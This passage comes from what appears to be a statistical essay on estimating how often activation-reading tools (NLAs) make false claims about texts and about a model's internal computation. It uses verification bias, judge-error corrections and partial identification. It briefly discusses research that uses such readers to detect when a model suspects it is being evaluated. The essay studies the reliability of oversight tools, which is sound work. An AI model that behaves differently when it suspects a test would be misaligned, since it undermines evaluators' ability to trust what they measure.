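The researcher can also work group by group, multiplying each group's error rate by its share of all claims: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two calculations always agree. Poststratification is survey researchers' term for reweighting a sample to match a population whose makeup they know. In the paper's example, a Korean health study had recruited too many older people, and reweighting by age and sex moved the estimated share of smokers only from 25.7 to 26.5 percent. The correction is large when the sample is lopsided and the groups differ a lot, as in the table.

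Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 95 percent interval for the 42 percent estimate runs from about 31 to 53 percent, slightly wider than a simple random sample of 100 would give, because half of the checks went to a fifth of the claims.

The weights also determine which population the estimate describes. Lek and colleagues weight their 12 classification tasks equally, so their assertion risks describe a collection of texts with equal shares of all 12. If none of those tasks resembles a coding transcript, changing the weights can't give the right figure for someone who applies the same NLA mainly to coding transcripts.

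For the weighted estimate to be right, claims with the same recorded features must have the same chance of a check whether they are true or false:

P(checked | x, false) = P(checked | x, true)

The checked and unchecked claims within each group therefore have the same expected error rate. Rubin called this kind of condition "missing at random". The name is confusing because the chance of being checked can vary widely between groups. When every claim has the same chance of being checked, as in a simple random draw, the term is "missing completely at random".

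### When a first verdict decides who gets the second

In medicine, the recorded feature that determines who gets checked is often the result of the test under study. Doctors who screen men for prostate cancer with a blood test usually recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold, so researchers learn little about the men below it. The resulting error is called verification bias. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, explains Begg and Greenes's correction, which applies the disease rate among verified patients with a given test result to unverified patients with the same result.

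The same bias arises when a cheap language model screens a reader's claims and a person rechecks mostly the ones it flags. Suppose the model flags 400 of 1,000 claims as false. The person checks 200 of the flagged claims and finds 160 false (80 percent), then checks 30 of the other 600 and finds 3 false (10 percent). Of the claims the person checked, 163 of 230 are false, or 71 percent. The correction applies each rate to its whole group, which gives 320 + 60 = 380 false claims, or 38 percent.

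The correction also lowers the model's apparent sensitivity, the share of false claims it catches, and raises its apparent specificity, the share of true claims it passes. Among the checked claims, the model caught 160 of the 163 false ones, a sensitivity of 98 percent. The corrected figure is 320 of 380, or 84 percent. Specificity rises from 40 to 87 percent. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes the same errors for screening tests in general, with uncorrected sensitivity too high and uncorrected specificity too low.

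The correction works only if the person chose at random within the flagged claims and within the unflagged ones. If the person picked the 30 unflagged claims because they looked suspicious, 10 percent is probably too high for the other unflagged claims.

### Checking that depends on the truth

Sometimes a claim's truth affects its chance of being checked even after the researcher has accounted for every recorded feature. In an extreme example from Oh and colleagues, every obese person avoids a health survey because they are obese. The survey then finds an obesity rate of zero, and no set of weights can correct it.

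With readers, this can happen when a judge skips the claims it can't settle, as Zhang and Turner's judge did. The judge can easily confirm a true quotation because the words are in the text, but it may find nothing to compare with an invented detail about the author. If false claims are harder to settle, the judge will skip them more often and the measured error rate will be too low. The bias could also go the other way, because some false claims are obvious.

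Suppose a judge settles 100 of 1,000 claims and finds 20 of the 100 false. Let k be the chance that a false claim is settled divided by the chance that a true claim is. The odds of falsehood among the settled claims are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and these are k times the odds among all 1,000 claims. The odds among all the claims are therefore 0.25/k.

| False claims get a verdict ... | k | True error rate |
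|---|---|---|
| four times as often as true ones | 4 | 6% |
| twice as often | 2 | 11% |
| equally often | 1 | 20% |
| half as often | 1/2 | 33% |
| a quarter as often | 1/4 | 50% |

All five rows are consistent with the same 100 verdicts. To estimate k, the researcher would need to know how many of the 900 unsettled claims are false, which is what they are trying to find out. De Groot and colleagues therefore write that nobody can test the assumption behind the correction "with the data at hand". Settling more claims in the same way would narrow the interval around 20 percent but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

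The same problem arises when selection depends on an unrecorded feature. If an auditor checks whichever claims seem odd and doesn't record what made them odd, each claim's chance of being selected is unknown. Published case studies have a related problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate the conclusions of each of their case studies, which is good evidence for those conclusions. But a set of examples whose conclusions were all corroborated can't show how often an NLA suggests a wrong one.

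Knowing why some cases went unchecked can make the assumption more or less believable. In the prostate screening study that Day and colleagues analyze, 17 men had at least one positive result but withdrew before a biopsy. Their baseline demographics were similar to those of the men who stayed, and none of the 17 knew which of his tests had come back positive, so it is reasonable to treat their missing biopsies as unrelated to whether they had cancer. In an older study that de Groot and colleagues describe, 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy didn't have one, and the reasons are unknown, so the same argument can't be made.

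A researcher who studies context claims is in a better position than either group of doctors. The researcher can draw claims at random before anyone has looked at them, then spend as much effort as needed to check each one. Only claims that can't be settled from the text will remain unresolved, such as the one about the harbor clerk in the ferry example, and the researcher can report how many there are.

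### Claims with no chance of a check

Random and weighted sampling share another requirement, which is easy to overlook because context claims usually meet it. Every kind of claim in the population must have some chance of being checked:

π(x) > 0 for every x that occurs

The positivity condition requires π(x) to be greater than 0 for every group. If π(x) is 0 for some group, its weight is one divided by zero, which is undefined. Working group by group doesn't help either, because there are no verdicts from which to compute that group's error rate.

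Suppose the person in the screening example had checked only flagged claims. The estimate of 320 false claims among the 400 flagged would stand, but anywhere from none to all of the other 600 could be false, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 32 to 92 percent. Day and colleagues point out that the Begg and Greenes correction necessarily fails when no one with a negative result gets the definitive test, and they repeat others' advice to verify a random share of those people.

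The study's data come very close to this failure. Of the 403 men with complete results, 221 had three negative tests, and only one of those had a biopsy. He wasn't chosen at random; he had the biopsy because a computer system had spotted a lesion on his scan. The formula still runs with one verified man, but his result then stands for the other 220.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways the condition can fail. In a failure of stochastic positivity, a group that could have been in the sample is missing by chance, and a larger sample can fix this. If a reader makes only a few claims about dates, for instance, a sample of 100 may contain none, and the researcher can go back and draw some. In a failure of deterministic positivity, the group could never have been in the sample. The paper's example is the effect of pregnancy on heart disease in the whole US population,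 many of whom can't become pregnant. A larger sample can't fix this, because the data would lack the necessary cases even if the study included everyone.

Untested computation claims are a deterministic failure. Under Lek and colleagues' rules, for instance, their chance of a verdict is exactly zero, and changing the judge's instructions would not change that. Doctors face much the same problem with scans for distant tumors. They can biopsy a spot that lights up, but when the scan is clear, de Groot and colleagues ask "where to biopsy?" because the scan shows no spot to sample.

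Weighting on other features, such as specificity, does not by itself close the gap. Suppose 90 percent of a reader's computation claims are thematic and 10 percent are specific. With the error rates from the earlier table, context claims reweighted to that mix would have an error rate of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 percent. Using this figure as an estimate of e_U assumes that a thematic claim about the model's plans is as likely to be true as a thematic claim about the text. The 100 verdicts can't test that assumption because they all concern the text.

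No statistical model, however flexible, removes the difficulty. Zivich and colleagues show that a regression can fill an empty cell in a table if we assume that two features don't interact. Likewise, a regression trained on context claims will return an error rate for any computation claim, but only because someone has assumed in advance how much a claim's subject affects its error rate.

Testing some computation claims doesn't restore positivity, because the remaining computation claims still have no chance of being checked. The verdicts on the tested claims also come from a different reference standard. De Groot and colleagues warn against pooling results from different standards, using the example of a test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who passed were supposed to get a follow-up by telephone. When de Groot and colleagues corrected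 for this difference, using 181 patients who had passed but had an X-ray anyway, the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture fell below the desired 97 percent. They advise reporting the results for each standard separately, and the same advice suits a study that checks some claims against a text and others by experiment.

Zivich and colleagues list three responses to a deterministic failure. A researcher can narrow the question to the population that the data cover, which here means reporting e_C and saying nothing about e_U. The researcher can also report bounds instead of a single number, although the bounds for e_U are still 0 and 100 percent. Finally, the researcher can adopt a model that links the two kinds of claim and defend it on grounds other than the checked sample.

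## How is an error rate corrected when the checker makes mistakes?

Most published counts use a language model as the judge, and it flags some true claims as false and passes some false ones. These mistakes rarely cancel out, so the share of claims the judge flags usually differs from the share that are false. Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation of their figures. Statisticians have two main ways to correct the flagged share, and both need a set of claims that people have checked against the reference standard.

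### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The older method comes from medical screening. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and derived a correction. The method applies to a reader's claims if "this claim is false" counts as the positive result. Sensitivity is then the share of false claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it passes.

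Let p be the share of all claims that the judge flags, and e the share that are false. The flagged claims consist of false claims that the judge caught and true claims that it flagged by mistake, so

p = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 50 percent of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected error rate is 0.35 / 0.75, or 46.7 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, 467 are false, and the judge flags 420 of them along with 80 of the 533 true ones, for a total of 500. If the specificity were 0.75, the corrected rate would be 0.25 / 0.65, or 38.5 percent.

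The raw rate is too high when few claims are false, because most of the judge's mistakes are then false alarms, and too low when most claims are false, because missed errors then outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges and shows that the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true error rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, that is 60 percent.

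The assertion risks of the released NLAs are all above 60 percent, so a judge like this one would have understated them. Correcting for its mistakes would raise the figure for the Gemma-3-27B NLA from 76.3 to 81.7 percent, and the figure for the Qwen2.5-7B NLA from 92.6 to 103 percent, which is impossible. Sampling error aside, a judge that catches 90 percent of bad claims can't flag 92.6 percent of all claims, even if every claim is bad. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this happens when the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the observed rate. Lek and colleagues' judge must therefore have a sensitivity of about 0.93 or more on those explanations, unless it does worse than chance.

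A corrected assertion risk would still be only the upper end of the range for e_C. The lower end is the share of claims that contradict the text, and correcting it requires separate sensitivity and specificity values for detecting contradictions.

### Uncertainty about the judge

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of checked claims. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected rate. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is

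[ p(1 − p)/n + e² Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − e)² Sp(1 − Sp)/r ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of claims the judge read, and m and r are the numbers of false and true claims in the validation subsample.

Take the first example again, with 10,000 judged claims. If the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85 were known exactly, the 95 percent interval around 46.7 percent would run from 45 to 48 percent. If they came from 100 false and 100 true claims, it would run from 40 to 53 percent. Having the judge read a million more claims would barely help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the judge. (These intervals treat claims as independent, so they are too narrow when errors cluster within explanations.)

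The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. A judge that flags 60 percent of false claims and 60 percent of true ones will flag 60 percent of any collection, whatever the error rate, so the flagged share contains no information about e, and the formula divides by zero. The estimate becomes very imprecise well before J reaches 0. With a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.55, J is 0.2, and the same 200 checked claims would give an interval from about 12 to 81 percent.

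Edwards and colleagues correct an estimate of HIV prevalence from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid test. A separate study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent. But the specificity was measured on 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

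*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, but the method only requires that J not be zero. Edwards and colleagues note that the formula also works for a test that is reliably wrong, because its sensitivity and specificity show that its results should be read in reverse.

*Common misconceptions about validation studies* (Fox, Lash and Bodnar, 2020) explains that which accuracy figures are valid depends on whether the validation sample was chosen by the truth, by the fallible measure or at random. In the earlier screening example, where a person rechecked mostly flagged claims, the formula gives an error rate of minus 51 percent with the uncorrected sensitivity and specificity, and the right answer of 38 percent after both are corrected for verification bias.

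### Prediction-powered inference

The newer method, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), starts from the machine's average verdict on a large dataset and subtracts its average error on a smaller set with known answers. This average error is called the rectifier. The method doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose a judge flags 50 percent of 10,000 claims. On 400 of these, chosen at random, it flags 52 percent, and people find that 47 percent are false. The judge flags five percentage points too many, so

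e = 50% − (52% − 47%) = 45%

The subtraction is justified because the 400 claims were drawn at random, which makes the judge's average error on them a fair estimate of its average error on all 10,000. The method needs no assumption about why or where the judge goes wrong, but it does require the judge to be independent of the checked claims. Researchers who adjust the judge's prompt until it does well on the 400 therefore need a fresh sample. If the people who check the claims make mistakes, the method estimates the error rate they would have reported if they had checked all 10,000 claims, rather than the true rate.

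The width of the interval depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If the judge flagged 40 true claims and missed 20 false ones among the 400, the interval runs from 41 to 49 percent. The people's verdicts alone would give 42 to 52 percent, and people would have had to check about 630 claims to match the combined estimate's precision.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the guarantee as one of validity whatever the quality of the predictions, with poor predictions merely failing to improve efficiency. In its basic form, the method can do worse than that. If the judge had flagged 120 true claims and missed 100 false ones, the estimate would still be 45 percent, but the margin of error would be about 7 points, compared with 5 points for the people's verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ, on the judge's contribution:

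e = 47% + λ × (50% − 52%)

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The program picks the value that minimizes the variance, so the result is essentially never less precise than with either setting. With the 40 false alarms and 20 misses, the best λ is about 0.7.

The same 400 claims also give a sensitivity (168 of 188) and a specificity (172 of 212) for the Rogan-Gladen formula, which allows a direct comparison.

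| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts only | 47.0% | 42 to 52% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 44.2% | 39 to 49% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 45.0% | 41 to 49% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 45.6% | 42 to 49% |

The Rogan-Gladen interval is the widest, even though it uses 10,000 more verdicts than the interval in the first row. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when the checked items are a random part of the data. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the 400 claims only to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and ignores the direct evidence they give about the overall error rate, which is that 47 percent of them were false.

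Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when they compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with using the same human labels for a direct estimate. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85 percent on both for the correction to do better, even at the most favorable error rate of 50 percent. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

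They still prefer Rogan-Gladen because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it can still give the right answer when the checked claims and the study's claims have different error rates. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 on both sets, but 60 percent of the checked claims are false, compared with 20 percent of the study's claims. The judge flags 60 percent of the checked claims, because its misses and false alarms cancel out, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction. The judge flags 30 percent of the study's claims, and that remains the estimate. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75, which is the correct 20 percent. This advantage matters little when the checked claims are a random subsample of the study's claims, because the two error rates then differ only by chance.

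### Borrowed accuracy figures

In epidemiology, validation is internal when the checked cases are a representative subset of the study, and external when they come from a different group. External validation takes less work because somebody else has already done the checking. But it assumes transportability, which here means the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. *Exposure Measurement Error Correction in Longitudinal Studies With Discrete Outcomes* states this assumption for external studies in general. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* advises researchers who borrow such figures to compare the two populations closely, especially on whatever affects the pattern of errors.

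The assumption fails when a test's error rates depend on some characteristic that is more common in one population than in the other (Ross, Cole and colleagues, 2024, *Leveraging External Validation Data*). The overall sensitivity and specificity then don't carry over. For example, a judge of explanations might correctly pass 95 percent of true quotations but only 75 percent of true descriptions. If the true claims in the validation set are half quotations and half descriptions, the judge's specificity there is 0.85. In a study where nine tenths of the true claims are descriptions, its specificity is 0.77, and the corrected rate in the first example drops from 46.7 to 40.3 percent. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for quotations and descriptions fixes this, but only if somebody recorded the type of each claim.

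A dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much a corrected rate can depend on figures measured elsewhere. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5 percent) tested positive. After adjustments, they reported that between 2.5 and 4.2 percent of the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of known cases. That implied a fatality rate of 0.12 to 0.2 percent, far below the 0.5 to 1 percent that others had estimated from areas with outbreaks.

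The specificity estimate came from earlier trials in which 399 of 401 people known to have no antibodies tested negative, a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. Two errors among 401 people are too few to rule out a rate of 1.5 percent, which would account for all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, redid the calculation with this uncertainty included and got an interval from 0 to 1.8 percent for the share of people with antibodies.

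A second problem is that a test's error rates can vary between studies. The researchers' revised report used more validation data, from 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity, but pooled them as if the error rates were the same in every study. Gelman and Carpenter note that the data are inconsistent with that assumption. When they let the rates vary, the interval widened to between 0 and 16 percent, because three studies provide very little information about how much sensitivity can vary. They narrowed it to between 0.1 and 2.1 percent only by assuming in advance that the variation was small.

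Language-model judges can mislead in the same way. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models more than doubled the error. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

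The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09). The correction divides any mismatch in the borrowed figures by J, so a small J makes the resulting error larger. Using separate figures for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful, running from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with checked answers from each model, got the direction right, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high.

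Fiedler recommends that researchers report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and check whether J differs between the models they compare. A comparison that passes this check can still be wrong. On math questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Using one judge to compare two readers carries the same risk, particularly if one reader writes mostly about themes and the other invents quotations.

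Even careful applications usually still rely partly on this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied the Rogan-Gladen correction and computed intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, which accounts for clustering. It acknowledges that the correction assumes the same sensitivity and specificity across all 65,704 pairs.

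### A judge with no reference standard

A researcher can estimate e_C without borrowing by having people check a few hundred of the study's own context claims, chosen at random, and using the results to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest.

Neither correction can be used on untested computation claims, because nobody knows whether any of them are true or false. Estimating a judge's sensitivity requires claims known to be false, estimating its specificity requires claims known to be true, and prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of claims with known answers. A judge's sensitivity and specificity on untested computation claims are therefore unknown, even if it has been validated on context claims.

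A judge will still return verdicts on claims about a model's computation, even though those claims can't be checked. Given a transcript and the claim "The model suspects a test", it can assess whether the transcript looks like a test, but not whether the model suspected one. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 computation claims as false. If its sensitivity and specificity were still 0.90 and 0.85, e_U would be 20 percent. But an invented claim about the model's reasoning may fit the transcript. If the judge caught only 35 percent of the false claims and passed 95 percent of the true ones, e_U would be 83 percent. The corrected e_C would be the same in both cases.

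Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to measure how often a model suspects that it is being evaluated. They couldn't compare the readings with the model's actual beliefs, so they tested whether the readings changed as expected. The readings showed suspicion more often on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic.

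This is good evidence that the readings track something relevant, but it doesn't reveal their error rate. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, the equation for p implies

difference in readings = J × difference in true rates

Suppose an NLA reports suspicion in 30 percent of evaluation transcripts and 5 percent of ordinary ones, a difference of 25 points. The true difference could also be 25 points if the NLA is perfectly accurate, or it could be 83 points if the NLA is inaccurate, with a J of 0.3.

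Researchers could measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on tested computation claims, because those have a reference standard. Applying the results to untested claims would be external validation. The usual advice is to compare the two populations, but that would be hard here because the judge's pattern of errors on untested claims is unknown.

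## What must be assumed to carry the error rate over to claims about computation?

Careful sampling and an accurate judge can give a precise estimate of e_C, but they don't show whether an untested claim about computation is correct. Estimating e_U therefore requires a further assumption about how the two kinds of claim relate. Weak assumptions are easy to defend but leave a wide range of possible values for e_U, while an assumption strong enough to yield a single value is much harder to justify.

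### Two situations with the same data

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines when data can determine a quantity. The quantity is identifiable, under a set of assumptions, if any two complete models of the world that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give it the same value. Finding two such models with different values of e_U is therefore enough to prove that e_U is not identifiable.

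Data on context claims alone don't restrict e_U at all. Suppose a researcher has a collection of texts, a reader's explanations and a correct verdict on every context claim. Every untested computation claim could be true, so that when an explanation contains the claim "The model is planning to rhyme on 'rabbit'", the target model does have that plan. Every untested computation claim could also be false, so that the model has no plan at the end of the first line and finds its rhyme only when it reaches the word that must rhyme. The texts, explanations and verdicts on context claims are the same in both cases, so e_C is the same too, but e_U is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If only some of the computation claims are true, e_U can take any value in between.

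The researcher also has the target model, whose weights and activations determine what it computed, so at most one of these situations can be real. But finding out which one requires testing the computation claims, and nobody has a test for the claims that remain unchecked.

The proof needs the computation claims to be compatible with one another. If an explanation contains both "The model suspects a test" and "The model does not suspect a test", exactly one is false, whatever the model was doing. With 50 such pairs among 1,000 computation claims, their error rate e_U must lie between 5 and 95 percent. This small restriction comes entirely from comparing computation claims with each other, without using the context claims.

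*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that identification problems are fundamentally different from finite-sample problems. The researcher could not tell situations A and B apart even after checking every context claim the reader will ever make.

### Worst-case bounds

Economists often respond to this kind of problem by reporting the full range of values the data allow. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value. The statistician William Cochran used worst-case ranges for surveys with missing answers in 1953, but gave them up because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski revived the approach in 1989.

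Suppose a reader makes 1,000 claims, of which 700 are context claims and 300 are untested computation claims. Researchers check all 700 context claims and find that 40 percent, or 280, are false. Any number of the 300 computation claims could be false, so the total number of false claims is between 280 and 580, for an overall error rate between 28 and 58 percent.

This range is 30 percentage points wide, the same as the share of claims without a verdict. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives this as a general result for missing outcomes, and recommends starting with such bounds because they have the greatest possible credibility.

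The range of 28 to 58 percent describes all 1,000 claims together. For the 300 computation claims alone, the range is still 0 to 100 percent. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were about computation, the overall range would be five points wide, but the range for those 50 would still be 0 to 100 percent. A narrow range for a reader's overall error rate can therefore mislead an auditor who mainly wants to know about the model's plans.

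Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by recording why each outcome is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, in which people's HIV status was missing for several different reasons. It could also help to divide the computation claims by why they are unchecked. Suppose an experiment could settle 100 of the 300 computation claims, and tests on a random sample of those 100 suggest that half are false. The estimated total is then between 330 and 530 false claims, or 33 to 53 percent, because the other 200 computation claims could still all be true or all be false.

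*Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that researchers who report only bounds can miss relevant information, because two datasets can give the same bounds even though one of them contains strong evidence about part of the population. For example, a reader with an e_C of 5 percent and a reader with an e_C of 90 percent both have bounds of 0 and 100 percent on e_U. Reporting e_C next to those bounds shows the difference between the two readers.

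### Assumptions that would give a number

Between making no assumptions and assuming enough to get a single number there is, in the words of *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a "vast middle ground". It helps to start from the end that gives a number. Let x stand for the recorded features of a claim, such as its specificity or its length. The main assumption is that claims with the same features are equally likely to be false whether they concern the text or the model:

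P(false | x, computation) = P(false | x, context)

If this holds, a researcher can take the error rates of the context claims, group by group, and average them according to the mix of computation claims:

e_U = Σ P(x | computation) × P(false | x, context)

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the same formula with a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles measure a treatment's effect in each age group and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can average the Los Angeles results, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population.

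The formula also requires every group that contains computation claims to contain some checked context claims. This conflicts with the first requirement, because narrower groups make equal error rates more believable but are less likely to contain both kinds of claim. For example, a group limited to "claims about the model's plans" contains no context claims. A broader group, "claims that somebody plans something", would include checkable statements such as "The narrator plans to leave town". But then the researcher has to assume that a reader is as reliable about the model's plans as about a character's, which is a large part of what was in doubt.

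"False" also has to mean the same thing for both kinds of claim. A context claim is false if it misdescribes the text. A claim such as "The model suspects a test" can be judged by at least two standards. The loose one requires only that some internal state distinguish tests from ordinary use, while the strict one also requires that state to be a suspicion. Šekrst and Geld point out that the experiments Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to corroborate their readings would give the same results if the state merely registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. The same set of claims could have a low e_U by the loose standard and a high e_U by the strict one.

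Denamganaï draws a related distinction between facts that an activation determines and facts about the whole computation that produces it and follows from it. One activation doesn't determine everything the model does next, because later layers also use the activations at earlier positions. A reader could correctly say that an activation contains the word "rabbit" and still be wrong that the model was going to use the word. Anyone who transfers an error rate has to say whether explanations are judged against the activation or the whole computation.

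### What a selection diagram asserts

An assumption that error rates are equal is easier to examine when it is given with a reason. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such reasons with selection diagrams. An ordinary causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. A selection diagram adds a square node, S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The missing arrows are the important part, because having no arrow from S to a variable means assuming that the same mechanism produces that variable in both populations.

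Here the two populations are context claims and computation claims. Suppose a claim's chance of being false depends on its signal strength, meaning how clearly the activation holds the information the claim is about. Researchers record whether a claim is thematic or specific, but not its signal strength.

In the earlier example of 1,000 context claims, 10 percent of the thematic claims were wrong, as were 50 percent of the specific ones and 42 percent overall. Reweighting these rates to a set of computation claims that was 90 percent thematic gave an estimated error rate of 14 percent. Whether 14 percent is a good estimate of e_U depends on why the computation claims are more thematic.

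| Where S points | What differs between the two kinds of claim | Value of e_U |
|---|---|---|
| To specificity, which itself affects errors | The mix of thematic and specific claims | 14%, by reweighting |
| To specificity, which is only a matter of wording | How vaguely the reader words a claim with a given signal strength | 42%, without reweighting |
| To signal strength | How clearly the activation holds the information | Unknown unless someone measures signal strength |
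| To falsehood | How often the reader errs, even at the same signal strength and specificity | Anywhere from 0 to 100% |

The first two rows give very different answers from the same data. In the second row, the reader has equally good information about the text and the model, but tends to write about the model in general terms. Vague wording then doesn't make the claims more accurate, and reweighting introduces an error. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example, in which researchers group patients by language proficiency, which has no effect on the treatment but is related to age. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and differ only in how early they acquire language skills, the researchers should apply the Los Angeles result to New York unchanged.

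The third row describes a less obvious failure. Suppose that claims with a strong signal are false 10 percent of the time and claims with a weak signal 90 percent of the time, whatever their subject. If 90 percent of thematic context claims have a strong signal, their error rate is 18 percent. If only 30 percent of thematic computation claims have one, their error rate is 66 percent. The error rates for thematic claims about the text and about the model differ this much even though the reader turns signals into sentences in the same way for both.

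Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone can't settle whether a result transfers, because the question is causal. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether what two populations have in common overrides their differences. Its algorithm makes that decision for any given diagram, but researchers have to supply the diagram, which requires knowing how readers produce their claims. If the diagram has an arrow from S to every variable, the two populations have no known mechanism in common and nothing transfers.

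Researchers seldom state these assumptions in print. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that they prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because warning of a threat sounds prudent and avoids the criticism that an explicit assumption invites. The warning by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues about unverifiable claims fits this description fairly well, since it doesn't specify what verifiable and unverifiable claims would need to have in common for an error rate to carry over.

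### A floor or a ceiling

A researcher who can't defend equal error rates might still be able to defend the ceiling (e_U ≤ e_C) or the floor (e_U ≥ e_C). For the reader with 700 context claims and an e_C of 40 percent, the ceiling puts e_U between 0 and 40 percent and the overall error rate between 28 and 40 percent. The floor puts e_U between 40 and 100 percent and the overall rate between 40 and 58 percent.

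An assumption about ordering is easy to get wrong, even though it seems modest. Suppose that, at every level of specificity, the reader's claims about the model are less reliable than its claims about the text.

| | Thematic claims false | Specific claims false | Share of claims that are thematic | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context claims | 10% | 50% | 20% | 42% |
| Computation claims | 20% | 60% | 90% | 24% |

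Computation claims have the higher error rate in both groups but the lower one overall, because most of them are thematic and thematic claims are less often wrong. So even a convincing argument that readers find it harder to describe a model than a text would not establish that e_U ≥ e_C. If the argument covers each group separately, it supports a lower bound on e_U only after the checkable claims are reweighted to match the mix of computation claims. Here that bound is 14 percent instead of 42 percent.

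Šekrst and Geld propose a minimum standard as part of a condition they call "stakes", under which an explanation needs more support when acting on a mistake would do more harm. They reason that people earn trust through a track record, which a verbalizer lacks, so its developers should publish its known error rate next to its reconstruction score. For exploratory work, they think this may be enough if the output also separates the clauses that identify a state from those that characterize it. In an audit, a characterization should first pass an intervention check.

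The proposal is a sensible reminder to be careful, but it lacks a premise needed to establish a bound. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that nothing guarantees equal confabulation rates for both subjects, which is as much a reason to expect a lower e_U as a higher one.

Claims that are hard to verify also aren't necessarily wrong more often. It almost certainly rained somewhere over the Pacific on March 3, 1412, though nobody can verify it. A guess at tonight's lottery numbers is easy to check and almost certainly wrong. Difficulty of verification could raise the error rate indirectly, since trainers can't correct mistakes they can't find, but that is an argument about training and needs its own evidence.

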